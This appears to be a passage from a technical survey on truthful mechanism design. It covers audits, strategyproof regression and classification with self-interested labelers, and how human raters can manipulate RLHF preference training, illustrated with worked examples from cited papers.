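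Reporting rankings also avoids the trial rounds, in which people may lose utility that the distortion doesn't include. With 100 actions and three people, the robot may carry out 300 actions, including ones that everybody dislikes, before it commits to one. Demonstrations are more useful when people can't easily rank the options without trying them.

### Lies that are impossible or expensive

Collegial mechanisms are one case of a broader model in which a person of one type can pass for another type but suffers a loss by doing so. In a collegial mechanism, this loss is β times the reward she gives up by not demonstrating her favorite. Under partial verification, each lie either causes no loss or is impossible, for instance because the assistant would detect it.

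*Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (Ceppi, 2018) discusses a version in which people cannot overstate how much they value anything. Suppose an office assistant assigns a meeting room so that as many people as possible can attend. It reads people's calendars, so an organizer can leave attendees out but can't invent any. If each organizer wants one particular slot, she has no reason to lie, because understating the slot's value could make her lose it and can't help her get it.

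Living with the consequences is not enough to keep organizers truthful if they would accept either of two slots. Suppose 10 people can attend Ann's meeting at 9:00 and 8 can at 10:00, while Ben's figures are 9 and 6. An assistant that maximizes total attendance would give Ben 9:00 and Ann 10:00, which serves 17 people, because the reverse serves only 16. If Ann falsely says that only 5 people can attend hers at 10:00, the total for that schedule appears to fall to 14, and the assistant gives her 9:00.

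Lying costs also undermine the revelation principle. *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart, 2017) gives the example of a buyer who wants to accept fresh and decent produce and reject rotten produce, but can judge it only by its looks. The seller gains 20 from a sale. It costs her 10 to make decent produce look fresh, 10 to make rotten produce look decent and 30 to make rotten produce look fresh.

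If the buyer accepts produce that looks decent, a seller with rotten produce will pay 10 to make it look decent. If the buyer accepts only produce that looks fresh, a seller with decent produce will pay 10 to make it look fresh, but a seller with rotten produce won't pay 30 to do the same, because they would gain only 20 from the sale. The buyer then makes the right decision every time, but only because sellers of decent produce misrepresent it. A truthful rule would have to accept produce that looks decent, and sellers would then disguise rotten produce to get it accepted.

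Kephart also works out when the revelation principle still holds. If there are no payments and anyone can pass for anyone else at some finite loss of utility, the principle is guaranteed to hold only if all of a person's lies reduce her utility by the same amount. In a collegial mechanism, a demonstration reduces her utility more the less she likes it, so the principle is not guaranteed to hold. A designer who considers only mechanisms with honest demonstrations may therefore miss better ones.

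Searching through the remaining mechanisms is difficult. In *Complexity of Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, Kephart and Conitzer (2015) show that deciding whether any mechanism can produce a given result is often NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large cases. According to *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021), finding the best mechanism under partial verification can be this hard even when there are only two outcomes and everyone has the same utilities.

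### Checking reports afterwards

An assistant can also make lying risky by auditing some reports. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) considers a resource that goes to one person in each round, such as the flatmates' parking space. The assistant doesn't know in advance how often each person will need it. In the paper's simplest mechanism, the person who reports the highest value wins, and the assistant then audits her with probability p. If it finds that she lied, it ignores her reports forever.

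A person gains at most 1 by lying, since that is the highest value the space can have on one evening. With p = 0.1, a lie also carries a 10 percent risk of losing all future use of the space, which deters anyone who expects that use to be worth more than 10. In any equilibrium with K people, the total welfare loss is at most K(K − 1)/p. For three flatmates over 1,000 evenings, the loss is at most 60, with about 100 audits.

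Dai and colleagues' main mechanism audits more often toward the end, when people have less to lose. It has an equilibrium in which the total loss is at most K² for K people, or 9 for three, however long the arrangement lasts, and the number of audits grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. But the constants are large. If the three win equally often and one of them always values the space at 0.5 or more, the formula gives about 580 audits in 1,000 rounds and about 1,100 in 10,000. For three flatmates, the simpler mechanism may be more practical.

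An audit may also fail to detect a lie. Suppose Ann has a 10 percent chance of getting her way if she is honest, a 60 percent chance if she exaggerates and isn't caught, and no chance if she is caught. If the assistant checks every report but detects only half the lies, exaggerating still gives her a 30 percent chance. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) shows that the best mechanism may then have to treat a range of extreme reports alike, which limits how much anyone can gain by exaggerating.

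Audits work best for claims about facts. A camera can show whether a flatmate used the parking space, but not whether she really prefers 25 degrees. A collegial mechanism can deal with tastes like this without the assistant having to detect a lie, because if she lies about her preference, she has to sit in a room that is too warm for her.

Honesty also requires no sacrifice in a collegial mechanism, since the honest demonstration is what a person would choose anyway. But a mechanism that requires evidence burdens honest people too. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) studies people who divide something too small to satisfy all their claims, and who must spend resources to support any claim, true or false. Honesty is optimal if proving a true unit of a claim never takes more resources than the person gains by claiming it, and faking a unit always takes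 at least as much as the person gains from it.

Suppose Ann needs 8 hours on a computing cluster and Ben needs 6, but only 10 are free. Under the Talmud's Contested Garment rule, each concedes to the other the hours they don't claim, and they split the rest equally. Ann gets 6 hours and Ben gets 4. Each extra hour that either of them claims, up to a total claim of 10, gets that person another half hour. They will be honest if proving they need an hour takes no more effort than half an hour on the cluster is worth to them, and faking that need takes at least that much.

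Dividing the hours in proportion to the claims fails if proving an honest claim takes any time at all. Depending on what the other person claims, claiming an extra hour can gain someone almost nothing or almost a full hour, so some honest claims are not worth proving. For N people, the rule that works under the widest range of conditions allows honest proof to take up to 1/N of an hour for each hour claimed, and requires faking to take at least 1 − 1/N. With ten colleagues, these limits are 0.1 and 0.9 of an hour. Even within them, honest people use some of the hours they are dividing to prove their claims.

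## Can a model learn from labels supplied by people with a stake in it?

Many assistants learn a general rule from examples that people have labeled, then apply it to unlabeled cases instead of asking people about every decision. A label can be a number, such as a temperature, or a category, such as "spam". If the rule affects the people who supply the labels, they may have a reason to label falsely.

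The fashion chain Zara uses regression, which fits a formula to numerical data, to predict how much stock each store will need. The formula draws on past sales and on requests from store managers, whose pay depends largely on their own store's sales. According to people who worked on the system, quoted in *Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010), managers often asked for more than they needed, especially when they suspected that a popular item would run short.

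In the simplest version of this problem, each person supplies one label. The features of her data point, such as the floor she lives on, are public, but only she knows her true label. She wants the model's prediction for her own point to be as close as possible to that label, and she doesn't care what it predicts for anyone else.

If the model is a constant that gives the same number for everybody, fitting it is the same problem as setting the thermostat. Least squares, the usual way to fit a model, minimizes the sum of the squared errors and gives the mean, so the third flatmate can get the 25 degrees she wants by reporting 37. Minimizing the sum of the absolute errors gives the median, which stays at 20 however much she exaggerates.

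When a model is trained to minimize squared error, a label has more influence the further it is from the model's prediction, so people can gain influence by exaggerating. Minimizing absolute error instead gives every label above the prediction the same influence, however far above it is.

### From a number to a line

The same reasoning applies to models with several coefficients. Suppose a building has one flat on each of three floors, and the temperature must change by the same amount from each floor to the next. From the first floor to the third, the tenants want 18, 24 and 20 degrees. Least squares gives them 19.7, 20.7 and 21.7. If the second-floor tenant reports 34 instead of 24, the temperatures rise to 23, 24 and 25. She gets the 24 degrees she wants, and the other two flats are each 5 degrees too warm for their tenants.

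Minimizing absolute error gives 18, 19 and 20. The second-floor tenant is 5 degrees too cold, but reporting 34 or even 100 would not help her, because the line would not move.

Dekel and colleagues prove that minimizing absolute error is strategyproof when each person supplies one label and the set of allowed models is convex, meaning it includes every blend of two allowed models. The rule also needs a fixed way of breaking ties. It resists lying by groups too, since any joint lie that changes the model leaves at least one of the liars worse off. Minimizing squared error is not strategyproof when there is more than one model to choose from and the models can't fit every possible set of labels perfectly. The same is true of any other convex measure of error that eventually rises more steeply than every straight line.

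### Other truthful ways to fit a line

Economists had already looked for truthful ways to fit a line. Perote and Perote-Pena (2003), in *Strategy-Proof Estimators for Simple Regression*, proposed a family of rules that choose the line's direction by taking medians of the directions between points in two groups. Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018), in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, found a mistake in that paper's proof and gave counterexamples. In one of them, a person who lies moves her prediction from 1 to 1.8, closer to her true label of 3.

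The guarantee holds if one group lies entirely to the left of the other. The rule is then the resistant line, a method statisticians already used. It chooses the line that makes the median error zero in each group.

To see why this is truthful, suppose some people lie and the line changes. Two different lines cross at most once, so in at least one group the new line lies entirely on one side of the old one, say above it. At least half of that group had true labels on or below the old line. If none of them had lied, their labels would all be below the new line, and the median error there could not be zero. So at least one of them lied, and the new line is further from that person's true label than the old one was.

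Chen and colleagues extend this method to any number of features. With d features, the rule needs d + 1 suitably separated groups, and it sets the median error, or the error at another fixed rank, to zero in each group. They don't know whether such groups can always be formed with a reasonable share of the people in each when there are two or more features.

They also show that minimizing absolute error stays truthful if the designer gives people different fixed weights or adds a convex penalty on the model. Machine learning often uses such penalties to keep a model from fitting its data too closely. For a constant model, Moulin's phantom voters are a convex penalty. The landlord who put two phantoms at 19 was in effect penalizing each degree away from 19.

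Similar-looking methods can fail. Quantile regression weights errors above and below the line differently, for example to predict a level that 40 percent of labels fall below. Nobody can gain by lying when it fits a constant, but people sometimes can when it fits a line. Another rule, for two people, draws the line so that each person's prediction is the other's label. Neither can affect her own prediction, so neither gains by lying alone, but if they swap labels, both get exactly the predictions they want.

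*Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites a laboratory experiment, *Strategic behavior in regressions*, in which people misreported more under least squares than under a resistant-line method that lets no one gain by misreporting.

### What truthful regression costs in accuracy

In the building, the absolute-error line has a total squared error of 25, which is 1.5 times the minimum of 16.7 from least squares. Chen and colleagues proved that, in general, no truthful rule that doesn't use randomness can guarantee less than 2 times the minimum. The best guarantee they had was n times the minimum for n people, which is useless for a large group.

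Huang and colleagues closed this gap. For a model with d coefficients, their rule guarantees a factor of d + 1 for any number of people, and they prove that no truthful rule without randomness can do better in general. The rule minimizes a weighted sum of absolute errors, where each person's weight is the square root of her leverage. Her leverage is how far the least-squares prediction for her moves when she raises her label by one unit. In the building, the leverages are 5/6, 1/3 and 5/6. Leverages always add up to the number of coefficients, which here is two (the line's height and slope).

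The proof splits a model's errors into two parts. One part is the same for every model, and its squared size is L, the least-squares minimum. The size of the other part is at most the weighted sum W. The rule makes W as small as possible, so its W is no larger than that of the least-squares model, which is at most √(dL) because the leverages add up to d. The total squared error is therefore at most

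L + dL = (d + 1)L.

This factor is 3 for a line but 21 for a model with 20 coefficients, which allows very poor predictions.

Lotteries can do much better if people's discomfort grows in proportion to the error. When the model is a single constant, the best lottery returns the mean label half the time and a randomly drawn person's label the other half. A randomly drawn label has twice the mean's squared error on average, so the lottery's expected squared error is 1.5 times the minimum. If one of n people exaggerates by 1 degree, the mean moves 1/n of a degree toward what she wants, and the lottery uses the mean half the time. But with probability 1/(2n) it draws her label and she ends up a full degree off, so she gains nothing on average. For larger models, Huang and colleagues draw about half as many people as there are coefficients, fit their labels exactly and use least squares for the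 rest. This keeps the factor below 2 for any number of coefficients.

If discomfort grows with the square of the error, people again lose almost nothing by exaggerating slightly, and Huang and colleagues prove that no truthful lottery can guarantee a factor below d + 1. A designer therefore needs to know how people's discomfort grows before using a lottery, but not before using the rule without chance.

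### When one person supplies several labels

Most people who train an assistant label more than one example, and minimizing absolute error then no longer guarantees that they do best by labeling truthfully. The problem appears even with yes-or-no labels. Suppose an office assistant will either announce every calendar change to the team or announce none, whichever contradicts fewer labels. Ann truthfully labels three past changes, two "announce" and one "don't". Ben labels two, both "don't". Announcing nothing contradicts two labels and announcing everything contradicts three, so the assistant announces nothing and gets two of Ann's three cases wrong. If she instead labels all three "announce", the assistant announces everything and gets only one of the three wrong by her true preferences.

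*Algorithms for strategyproof classification* (Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2012) uses an example with these numbers to show why minimizing total error gives people a reason to lie. Its remedy is to replace each person's labels with the option she would choose on her own before counting them. Ann then counts as three votes for "announce" without having to lie.

This rule makes at most three times the minimum number of errors, and no truthful rule that avoids chance can guarantee better. It does worst when someone's labels are almost evenly divided. If Ann labels 6 of her 11 cases "announce" and Ben labels all 11 of his "don't", the count is tied. If the assistant breaks the tie in Ann's favor, it makes 16 errors instead of 6. Choosing between the options at random, with odds proportional to the squares of their vote totals, reduces the worst-case factor to 2, the best a truthful rule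 can guarantee.

Dekel and colleagues use the same idea for regression. They find the model that best fits each person's labels, replace those labels with its predictions, and then fit one model to everyone's replaced labels. When the model is a constant or a line through the origin, this method is truthful and its total absolute error is at most three times the minimum. Again, no truthful rule without payments can guarantee a smaller multiple.

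Under this method, people can gain by misreporting their labels once the line can have any height and slope. Suppose Ann's labels are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 4, and Ben's are 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 2. If both report honestly, Ben's average error is 5/8. He can reduce it to 1/2 by reporting his second label as 1. Dekel and colleagues conjecture that with two or more coefficients and at least three labels per person, the only truthful rules that can produce every model are dictatorships. Dictatorships can produce models arbitrarily worse than the best one.

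### When everyone labels the same items

Classification, which sorts items into categories, is especially hard when people label different items. Meir and colleagues showed in earlier work that for some sets of allowed classifiers, the worst-case factor of every truthful rule that makes no random choices grows with the total number of labels. They get much better results by assuming that everyone labels the same items and cares about them equally.

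In one example, an office's managers all label the last 1,000 messages sent to the whole staff to train a spam filter. The head of research may mark every message from the sales department as spam, and the head of sales may mark them all as legitimate to protect them. The model also covers tenants who must agree on when their building's central heating runs, perhaps in blocks of at least three hours.

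Without randomness, the worst-case factor still grows in proportion to the number of people. But random dictatorship picks one manager at random and uses the filter that best fits her labels. With n managers, its factor is at most 3 − 2/n, whatever filters are allowed. When the managers are equally important, no truthful rule can guarantee a lower factor in general.

The proof follows from counting disagreements. Let eᵢ be the number of messages on which manager i disagrees with the best joint filter. If the assistant adopts manager i's labels, she disagrees with none of them, and any other manager j disagrees with at most eᵢ + eⱼ. Averaging over all pairs of managers gives at most 2 − 2/n times the minimum disagreement. If no allowed filter fits manager i's labels exactly, her favorite filter may get up to eᵢ of them wrong, which raises the factor to 3 − 2/n. The argument requires the managers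 to label the same messages. If each labeled only her own mail, one manager's favorite filter could be wrong about all of another's.

With three managers, random dictatorship contradicts on average at most 2.33 times as many labels as the best filter does. If the best filter contradicts 2 percent of the managers' labels, random dictatorship contradicts under 5 percent on average. But if the managers disagree so much that the best filter contradicts 30 percent, random dictatorship could contradict up to 70 percent on average, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin for each message.

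Random dictatorship also lets a manager who likes two filters equally choose her labels to get the one a colleague prefers. *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting* (2024) applies a negative result about joint lies of this kind to filters that must accept a fixed number of items.

### Labels as a sample of what people want

People usually care about future cases, and the labeled examples are only a sample of these. Meir and colleagues point out that no rule that learns from a sample can be exactly strategyproof, even with one user. Suppose most of a user's mail is spam, but every message in the sample happens to be genuine. She does better by labeling some of them "spam" so that the filter suits her other mail. Like the paperclip-maker, she misreports to help the assistant serve her.

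A larger sample makes such bad luck rarer. Dekel and colleagues show that, with high probability, a rule that is strategyproof for the sample is approximately strategyproof for what people care about. Halving the possible gain from lying takes about four times as many labels per person. *Strategyproof Learning with Advice* (2024) proves a similar result for rules that also receive an outside suggestion of a good model.

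The numbers can be large. For the choice between two options, Meir and colleagues guarantee an error rate within ε of twice the minimum if each of n people labels more than

50 ln(10n/ε)/ε²

cases and is honest whenever she can't gain by lying. For three people and ε = 0.1, that is about 28,500 labels each, although far fewer may be enough in practice.

Strategic labels can be more useful than honest ones. Under random dictatorship, a person who knows her own preferences well should label the sample the way her favorite overall filter would. Meir and colleagues find that if everyone does this, the number of examples needed no longer depends on the number of people.

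### Robust and truthful are different properties

Statisticians call a method robust if a few extreme data points cannot move the result far. The median and the resistant line are robust and truthful, and least squares is neither. This is partly because truthfulness requires some robustness. Chen and colleagues show that under any truthful regression rule that doesn't use randomness, the prediction for a person is the median of her label and two limits that depend only on the other labels. Once her label is beyond a limit, moving it further cannot change her prediction.

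But a rule that discounts distant labels too much can reward a different lie, in which people pretend to be more moderate than they are. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, the rule minimizes the sum of the square roots of the errors, which penalizes large errors even less than absolute error does. With labels 1, 2, 4 and 6, the best constant is 2. If the person who wants 6 reports 4 instead, the best constant becomes 4, which is closer to what she wants.

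A truthful rule removes the incentive to lie for one's own benefit, but it doesn't protect against typing errors or vandals. If the first-floor tenant in the building types 180 instead of 18, the absolute-error line passes through 180 and 20, and the rule sets the second floor to 100 degrees. No tenant would do this on purpose, because it would ruin her own flat too.

### What the labelers are assumed to want

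All these guarantees assume that a person's true label is also the prediction she wants. A Zara manager may expect to sell 50 coats but want 70 in stock. If her preferences have a peak at 70, a truthful rule will get her to report 70, which is honest but a poor forecast of sales. If she always wants more coats, her preferences have no peak, and even absolute error rewards exaggeration. When the prediction for her store is above her true label, she can raise it by reporting a number above the prediction. Dekel and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a trade union sets a common hourly wage based on reports of firms' profitability, and workers may overstate profitability to raise the wage.

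The regression results for single labels also assume that people care only about the prediction for their own point. Suppose the first-floor tenant's daughter lives on the second floor and wants 24 degrees. The mother can get it for her by reporting 28, which changes the line to 28, 24 and 20. People who rate search results have similar motives. An animal lover may give the car maker Jaguar's website an unfairly low score so that pages about the animal appear higher. People who compare a language model's replies may care about what it tells others.

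Some people want influence for its own sake. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) studies forecasters who try to gain as much influence as possible over an algorithm's predictions. Its method scores each forecast against what later happens and gives more influence to forecasters who score well, in a way that makes honesty their best strategy. The method works for elections and sports, but no later event will show whether a tenant really wanted 24 degrees.

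## Can preference training of language models resist strategic raters?

Companies that train language models usually ask people to compare replies instead of scoring them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from these comparisons to score every reply. It usually assumes that people pick a reply with score a over a reply with score b with probability

e^a / (e^a + e^b),

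so equal scores mean an even split and a large gap means near agreement. The company then trains the language model to write replies with high scores, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. All the comparisons go into one pool, and the reward model doesn't know who made which.

A single rater can change which reply wins in such a pool by misreporting her preferences. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that without the penalty, RLHF picks the reply that wins under a voting rule called the Borda count. With four replies, each rater's first choice gets 3 points, her second 2, her third 1 and her last none. Suppose two raters rank the replies A, B, C, D and a third ranks them B, A, C, D. A wins by 8 points to 7. If the third rater falsely marks A as worse than C and D, A drops to 6 points and the model learns to give B, her favorite.

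### One rater against the rest

Some newer methods estimate each rater's preferences separately and then look for a model that serves the whole group. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that raters can exploit these methods too. Their analysis assumes that every reply has measurable features and that a rater's utility is a weighted sum of these features. Only the rater knows her weights, so the trainer has to estimate them from her comparisons.

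Suppose the features are detail and humor. Rater 1 cares only about detail, so her weights are (1, 0), and rater 2 cares only about humor, with weights (0, 1). The model can give a mixed reply with features (1/2, 1/2) or a dry one with features (3/4, 0). The mixed reply is worth 1/2 to each rater, for a total of 1. The dry reply is worth 3/4 to rater 1 and nothing to rater 2, so a trainer who maximizes the total picks the mixed reply.

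Rater 1 can change the outcome by pretending to dislike humor. If she answers as though her weights were (1, −1), the mixed reply appears worth 0 to her and 1/2 in total, while the dry reply still appears worth 3/4 in total. The trainer then picks the dry reply, which raises her utility from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers the true total from 1 to 3/4.

The lie would be hard to spot in her answers. Under the reward model's formula, an honest rater 1 picks the dry reply over the mixed one 56 percent of the time, because she prefers it by only 1/4. She picks it 68 percent of the time to feign a dislike of humor.

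A method that maximizes the lowest utility among the raters has the same weakness. If rater 2 gives both features a weight of 1/2, honest answers again lead to the mixed reply, and the same lie gives rater 1 a utility of 3/4.

One liar can do much more damage than this. Suppose ten raters each give detail a weight of 0.1, and an eleventh gives humor a weight of 1. The model can give a detailed reply, which scores 0.99 for detail, or a reply full of emoji, which scores 0.01 for humor and 1 for emoji. Nobody cares about emoji, so the detailed reply is worth 0.99 in total and the emoji reply 0.01. But if the eleventh rater claims to care only about emoji, with a weight of 1, the emoji reply appears to be worth 1 and wins. She gains 0.01, while the total value to the group falls from 0.99 to 0.01.

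Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that a single strategic rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad. The example works because the liar is allowed to claim a weight of 1 while the others' true weights are only 0.1. If the trainer rescaled everyone's weights to the same overall size, the emoji lie would fail, but Rater 1's lie about humor would still succeed.

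### Why truthful training can be k times worse

A strategyproof method would remove all these lies, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, no such method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, however many comparisons each rater makes.

The proof treats training as an election. If every reply has a feature of its own, raters can rank the replies in any order, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. A truthful method that doesn't use randomness must then either follow one rater or choose between at most two replies. Suppose it follows Ann, who values reply A at 1 and reply B at 0.99, while the other k − 1 raters value A at 0 and B at 1. The method picks A, which is worth 1 in total, although B is worth almost k. A method limited to two replies does even worse when everybody dislikes both.

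In the proof for methods that use chance, each rater has a different favorite reply, but they all share a second choice that they like almost as much. Drawing a rater at random and choosing her favorite produces a total of about 1, while the shared reply would produce almost k. This argument leaves out some truthful methods. For example, the trainer could draw a rater and toss a coin between her top two replies, which would select the shared one half the time.

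The bound still holds, but showing this takes a harder example. Suppose each rater has 99 favorites of her own and ranks the shared reply hundredth, though she likes it almost as much as her favorites. A truthful method that treats replies alike can't give her hundredth choice more than a 1 percent chance of being chosen, just as in the example with 1,001 restaurants. Favoring certain replies in advance doesn't help, because the shared reply may not be one of them.

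### Taking the median of the raters' weights

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict what the model can do and settle for approximate strategyproofness. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has five steps:

1. For each rater, find the weights that make her comparisons most likely. Statisticians call this the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights behind her answers. The region shrinks as she makes more comparisons, and it is widest where her comparisons reveal least.
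3. Pick one point from every rater's region and take the median weight for each feature. Repeating this for all possible picks gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each way the model could behave by its value under the least favorable median in the set.
5. Choose the behavior with the highest score.

The last two steps make the method pessimistic. They keep it from choosing a behavior that looks good only because the raters made few relevant comparisons.

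The guarantees require the feature levels that the model can reach, averaged over its prompts, to form a box, meaning that any level of one feature can go with any level of the others. The median fails for the two replies above because they don't form a box. If a third rater with weights (3, 1) joins the first two, the median weights are (1, 1), and the mixed reply wins by 1 to 3/4. If rater 1 then claims a weight of 3 for detail, the medians become (3, 1), the dry reply wins by 2.25 to 2, and she gains 1/4. She couldn't do this in a box, because the method would choose the level of each feature separately. But a language model can't make a reply both as short and as thorough as possible, so many pairs of features will not form a box.

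Suppose each of k raters makes n comparisons and there are d features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the most a rater can gain by misreporting is, with high probability, about

κ√(d/n).

Here κ measures how poorly her comparisons cover the behaviors the model might learn. It must account for every possible behavior, because a lie could lead to any of them. A rater who makes four times as many comparisons can gain about half as much by lying.

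If everyone is honest, the loss in average welfare is at most about

√(d/k) + κ*k√(d/n),

where κ* measures only how poorly the comparisons cover the best behavior. The first term shrinks as raters join, but the second grows unless each rater also makes many more comparisons. Halving both terms takes 4 times as many raters and 64 times as many comparisons from each, or 256 times as many in total. The constants can be large too. If a reply's reward can be as high as 5, the terms containing n include a factor of about 150, because people with strong preferences nearly always choose the same way and so reveal little about how strong those preferences are.

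If the trainer knew the raters' reported weights exactly, honesty would be a dominant strategy. Estimation errors mean that raters can sometimes gain by lying. A pessimistic method may ignore a mild preference that it can't measure well, so a rater can benefit by exaggerating it. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because raters have no reason to reverse the direction of their preferences, and the bound on lost welfare still holds if they only exaggerate.

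### A majority vote on each feature

With enough comparisons, the five steps amount to a majority vote on whether the model should have more or less of each feature. Suppose the model's humor can range from −1 to 1. The best setting is 1 if the median weight on humor is positive, however small, and −1 if it is negative. With an odd number of raters, the median is positive exactly when most of the weights are.

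This is why exaggeration doesn't help, but it also means the method can choose an outcome that is worse for the raters in total. Suppose three raters give humor weights of 1, 1 and −5. The median is 1, so the model is as funny as it can be, which gives the raters 1, 1 and −5 units, or −3 in total. Setting humor to −1 would have given them a total of +3. A trainer could get the same result as the median by asking each rater whether she wants more or less humor, although comparisons may be easier when the features have no plain names.

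Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that their method approaches the best possible welfare as raters and comparisons increase. That requires the median weight to approach the mean, since total welfare depends on the mean. They assume that the raters' weights are independent draws from one distribution in which extreme values are rare, but this doesn't guarantee it. If two-thirds of a population have a weight of 1 and a third have a weight of −5, the mean is −1, but the median of a large sample is 1, and adding raters won't change it. The conclusion holds if the distribution's median equals its mean, as in a bell curve. It can fail when a minority cares much more than the majority.

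### Voting on each query

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies how a trainer should combine the weights that raters report, leaving estimation aside. In its setting, the model answers each query by choosing between two replies, possibly at random.

They summarize a model by its impact, which has one number for each feature. This number is how much more of that feature the model delivers than coin tosses would, averaged over the queries it will face. A rater's welfare is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the weight she gives that feature. Two models with the same impact are therefore equally good for every rater, even if their parameters differ.

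The possible impacts form a convex shape with flat faces, which the researchers call the impact space. The best model for the group is the one whose impact lies furthest in the direction of the average weights. Computers can find this impact easily, whereas maximizing welfare directly over the model's parameters is harder because welfare is a complicated function of them.

In impact space, a training method is strategyproof exactly when it works as if it offered each rater a menu of impacts that her own report can't change, and gave her the one she likes best.

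One way to meet this condition is to hold a vote on each query. The trainer uses each rater's reported weights to work out which of the two replies she would prefer, and counts that as her vote. The voting rule can be majority or any other rule under which an extra vote for a reply never makes the model less likely to give it. Lying can only switch some of a rater's votes to the reply she likes less, which can't help her on those queries. Since her utility is a sum over queries, lying can't help her overall either.

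Unlike the median of weights, this works even if the features don't form a box. When the three raters with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1) vote between the mixed reply and the dry one, the first and third prefer the dry reply, so it wins two votes to one without anyone lying.

### One model that stands in for a lottery

A vote on each query can also be proportional. If 70 percent of raters prefer one reply, the model gives it 70 percent of the time. This is the same as drawing a rater at random for each query and giving the reply she prefers, so it is a form of random dictatorship.

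Running the lottery literally would require a separate model for every rater. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can replace them all. Each point inside the impact space corresponds to one setting of the model's own weights, so the trainer can calculate the lottery's average impact and work backwards to a model that produces it. If that average lies on the edge of the space, a single model can come as close to it as the trainer likes. Every rater gets the same expected welfare as under the lottery, though the model doesn't have to match the lottery on each query.

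The worst case is again bad, because for any fixed odds of drawing each rater, some preferences make the lottery's share of the best possible welfare arbitrarily small. For the three raters with weights of 1, 1 and −5, suppose a query offers two replies that differ by one unit of humor. Always giving the less funny reply is worth 1.5 more in total than tossing a coin, while the lottery, which gives the funnier reply two times out of three, is worth 0.5 less.

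Wojtowicz and colleagues also measured the loss on four datasets of people's real choices about which patient should get a kidney, which organization should get donated food, whom a self-driving car should spare, and which language model reply was better. The language model dataset had 2,387 raters, and the researchers described each reply using 15 features. For each dataset, they estimated every person's weights and compared the lottery, which gave everyone equal odds, with the best possible model.

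| Decision | Majority's average lead (percentage points) | New choices the weights predicted | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 66 | 87.8% | 15.7% |
| Language model replies | 60 | 74.5% | 26.0% |
| Donated food | 52 | 79.5% | 31.0% |
| Self-driving cars | 41 | 60.1% | 41.8% |

The loss is a share of the best model's gain over coin tosses, so with the raters of language model replies, the lottery kept about three-quarters of that gain. It lost less where people agreed more. In the self-driving car data, the estimated weights predicted people's other choices only 60 percent of the time, so some of the apparent disagreement may be noise. The food data came from only 19 people.

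Some raters of language model replies were worse off under the lottery than under coin tosses, but the same was true under the model that maximized total welfare. When people's choices had almost no noise, welfare varied less between people under the lottery than under the other methods the researchers compared.

### When ordinary RLHF is truthful

In the same paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues find that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's comparisons, is strategyproof in one limiting case. Kleine Buening and colleagues reach a seemingly contradictory result, but under different assumptions about raters and the trained model.

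Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a model trained on pooled comparisons has the same impact as a lottery that answers each query by drawing a rater at random and copying her choice. If raters are consistent and always pick the reply they prefer, the lottery is a proportional vote on each query, and nobody gains by picking a reply she likes less.

Real raters waver, and the reward model's formula treats wavering as a sign of weak preference. The honest rater 1 picks the dry reply over the mixed one only 56 percent of the time. Since she is one of two raters, picking it every time would raise the lottery's chance of giving the dry reply by about 22 percentage points. She gains more as she pretends to be more decisive. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled RLHF is manipulable whenever honest raters waver.

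Whether rater 1 is lying when she picks the dry reply every time depends on why she wavers. She is exaggerating if her 56 percent is meant to convey how weakly she prefers that reply, but she is following the instructions if she wavers out of carelessness. Kleine Buening and colleagues define honesty in the first way. In the limiting case raters never waver, so this kind of exaggeration is impossible, but the trainer can no longer tell from the comparisons who cares more and is left with a random dictatorship and its losses.

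The truthful case also requires the model to keep choosing replies at random, with the probabilities given by the reward model. If training pushes it to always give the highest-scoring reply, the outcome is the Borda winner. The rater who marked A as worse than C and D gained under that rule, although she never wavered. The result also assumes that the model meets the same mix of queries in use as in training. The examples from Kleine Buening and colleagues concern methods that estimate each rater's weights and then maximize a total or a minimum, so the limiting case doesn't cover them.

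### Giving accurate raters more weight

Some comparisons have a right answer that becomes known later. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, use the example of a navigation app whose language model reports on traffic. Drivers compare two statements, one that a road is congested and one that it is clear, and road sensors later show which was true. The platform trains the model on a weighted average of the drivers' reports, and each driver wants their own reports to carry as much weight as possible.

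Careless weighting rewards overconfidence. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 60 percent chance of congestion. The platform counts congestion as 1 and a clear road as 0. It gives her a weight of 1 if her report is within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 if it is further off but within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Her expected weight is 0.3 if she honestly reports 0.6, but 0.6 if she exaggerates and reports 0.8.

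Hao and Duan instead multiply each driver's weight after every round by

1 − α × (squared error),

where α is a small number. If the driver reports 0.6, her expected squared error is 0.24. It rises to 0.28 if she reports 0.8 and to 0.40 if she reports 1, so honesty keeps her expected weight as high as possible. If the sensors are wrong with a probability of at most ε, her best report differs from her true belief by at most ε.

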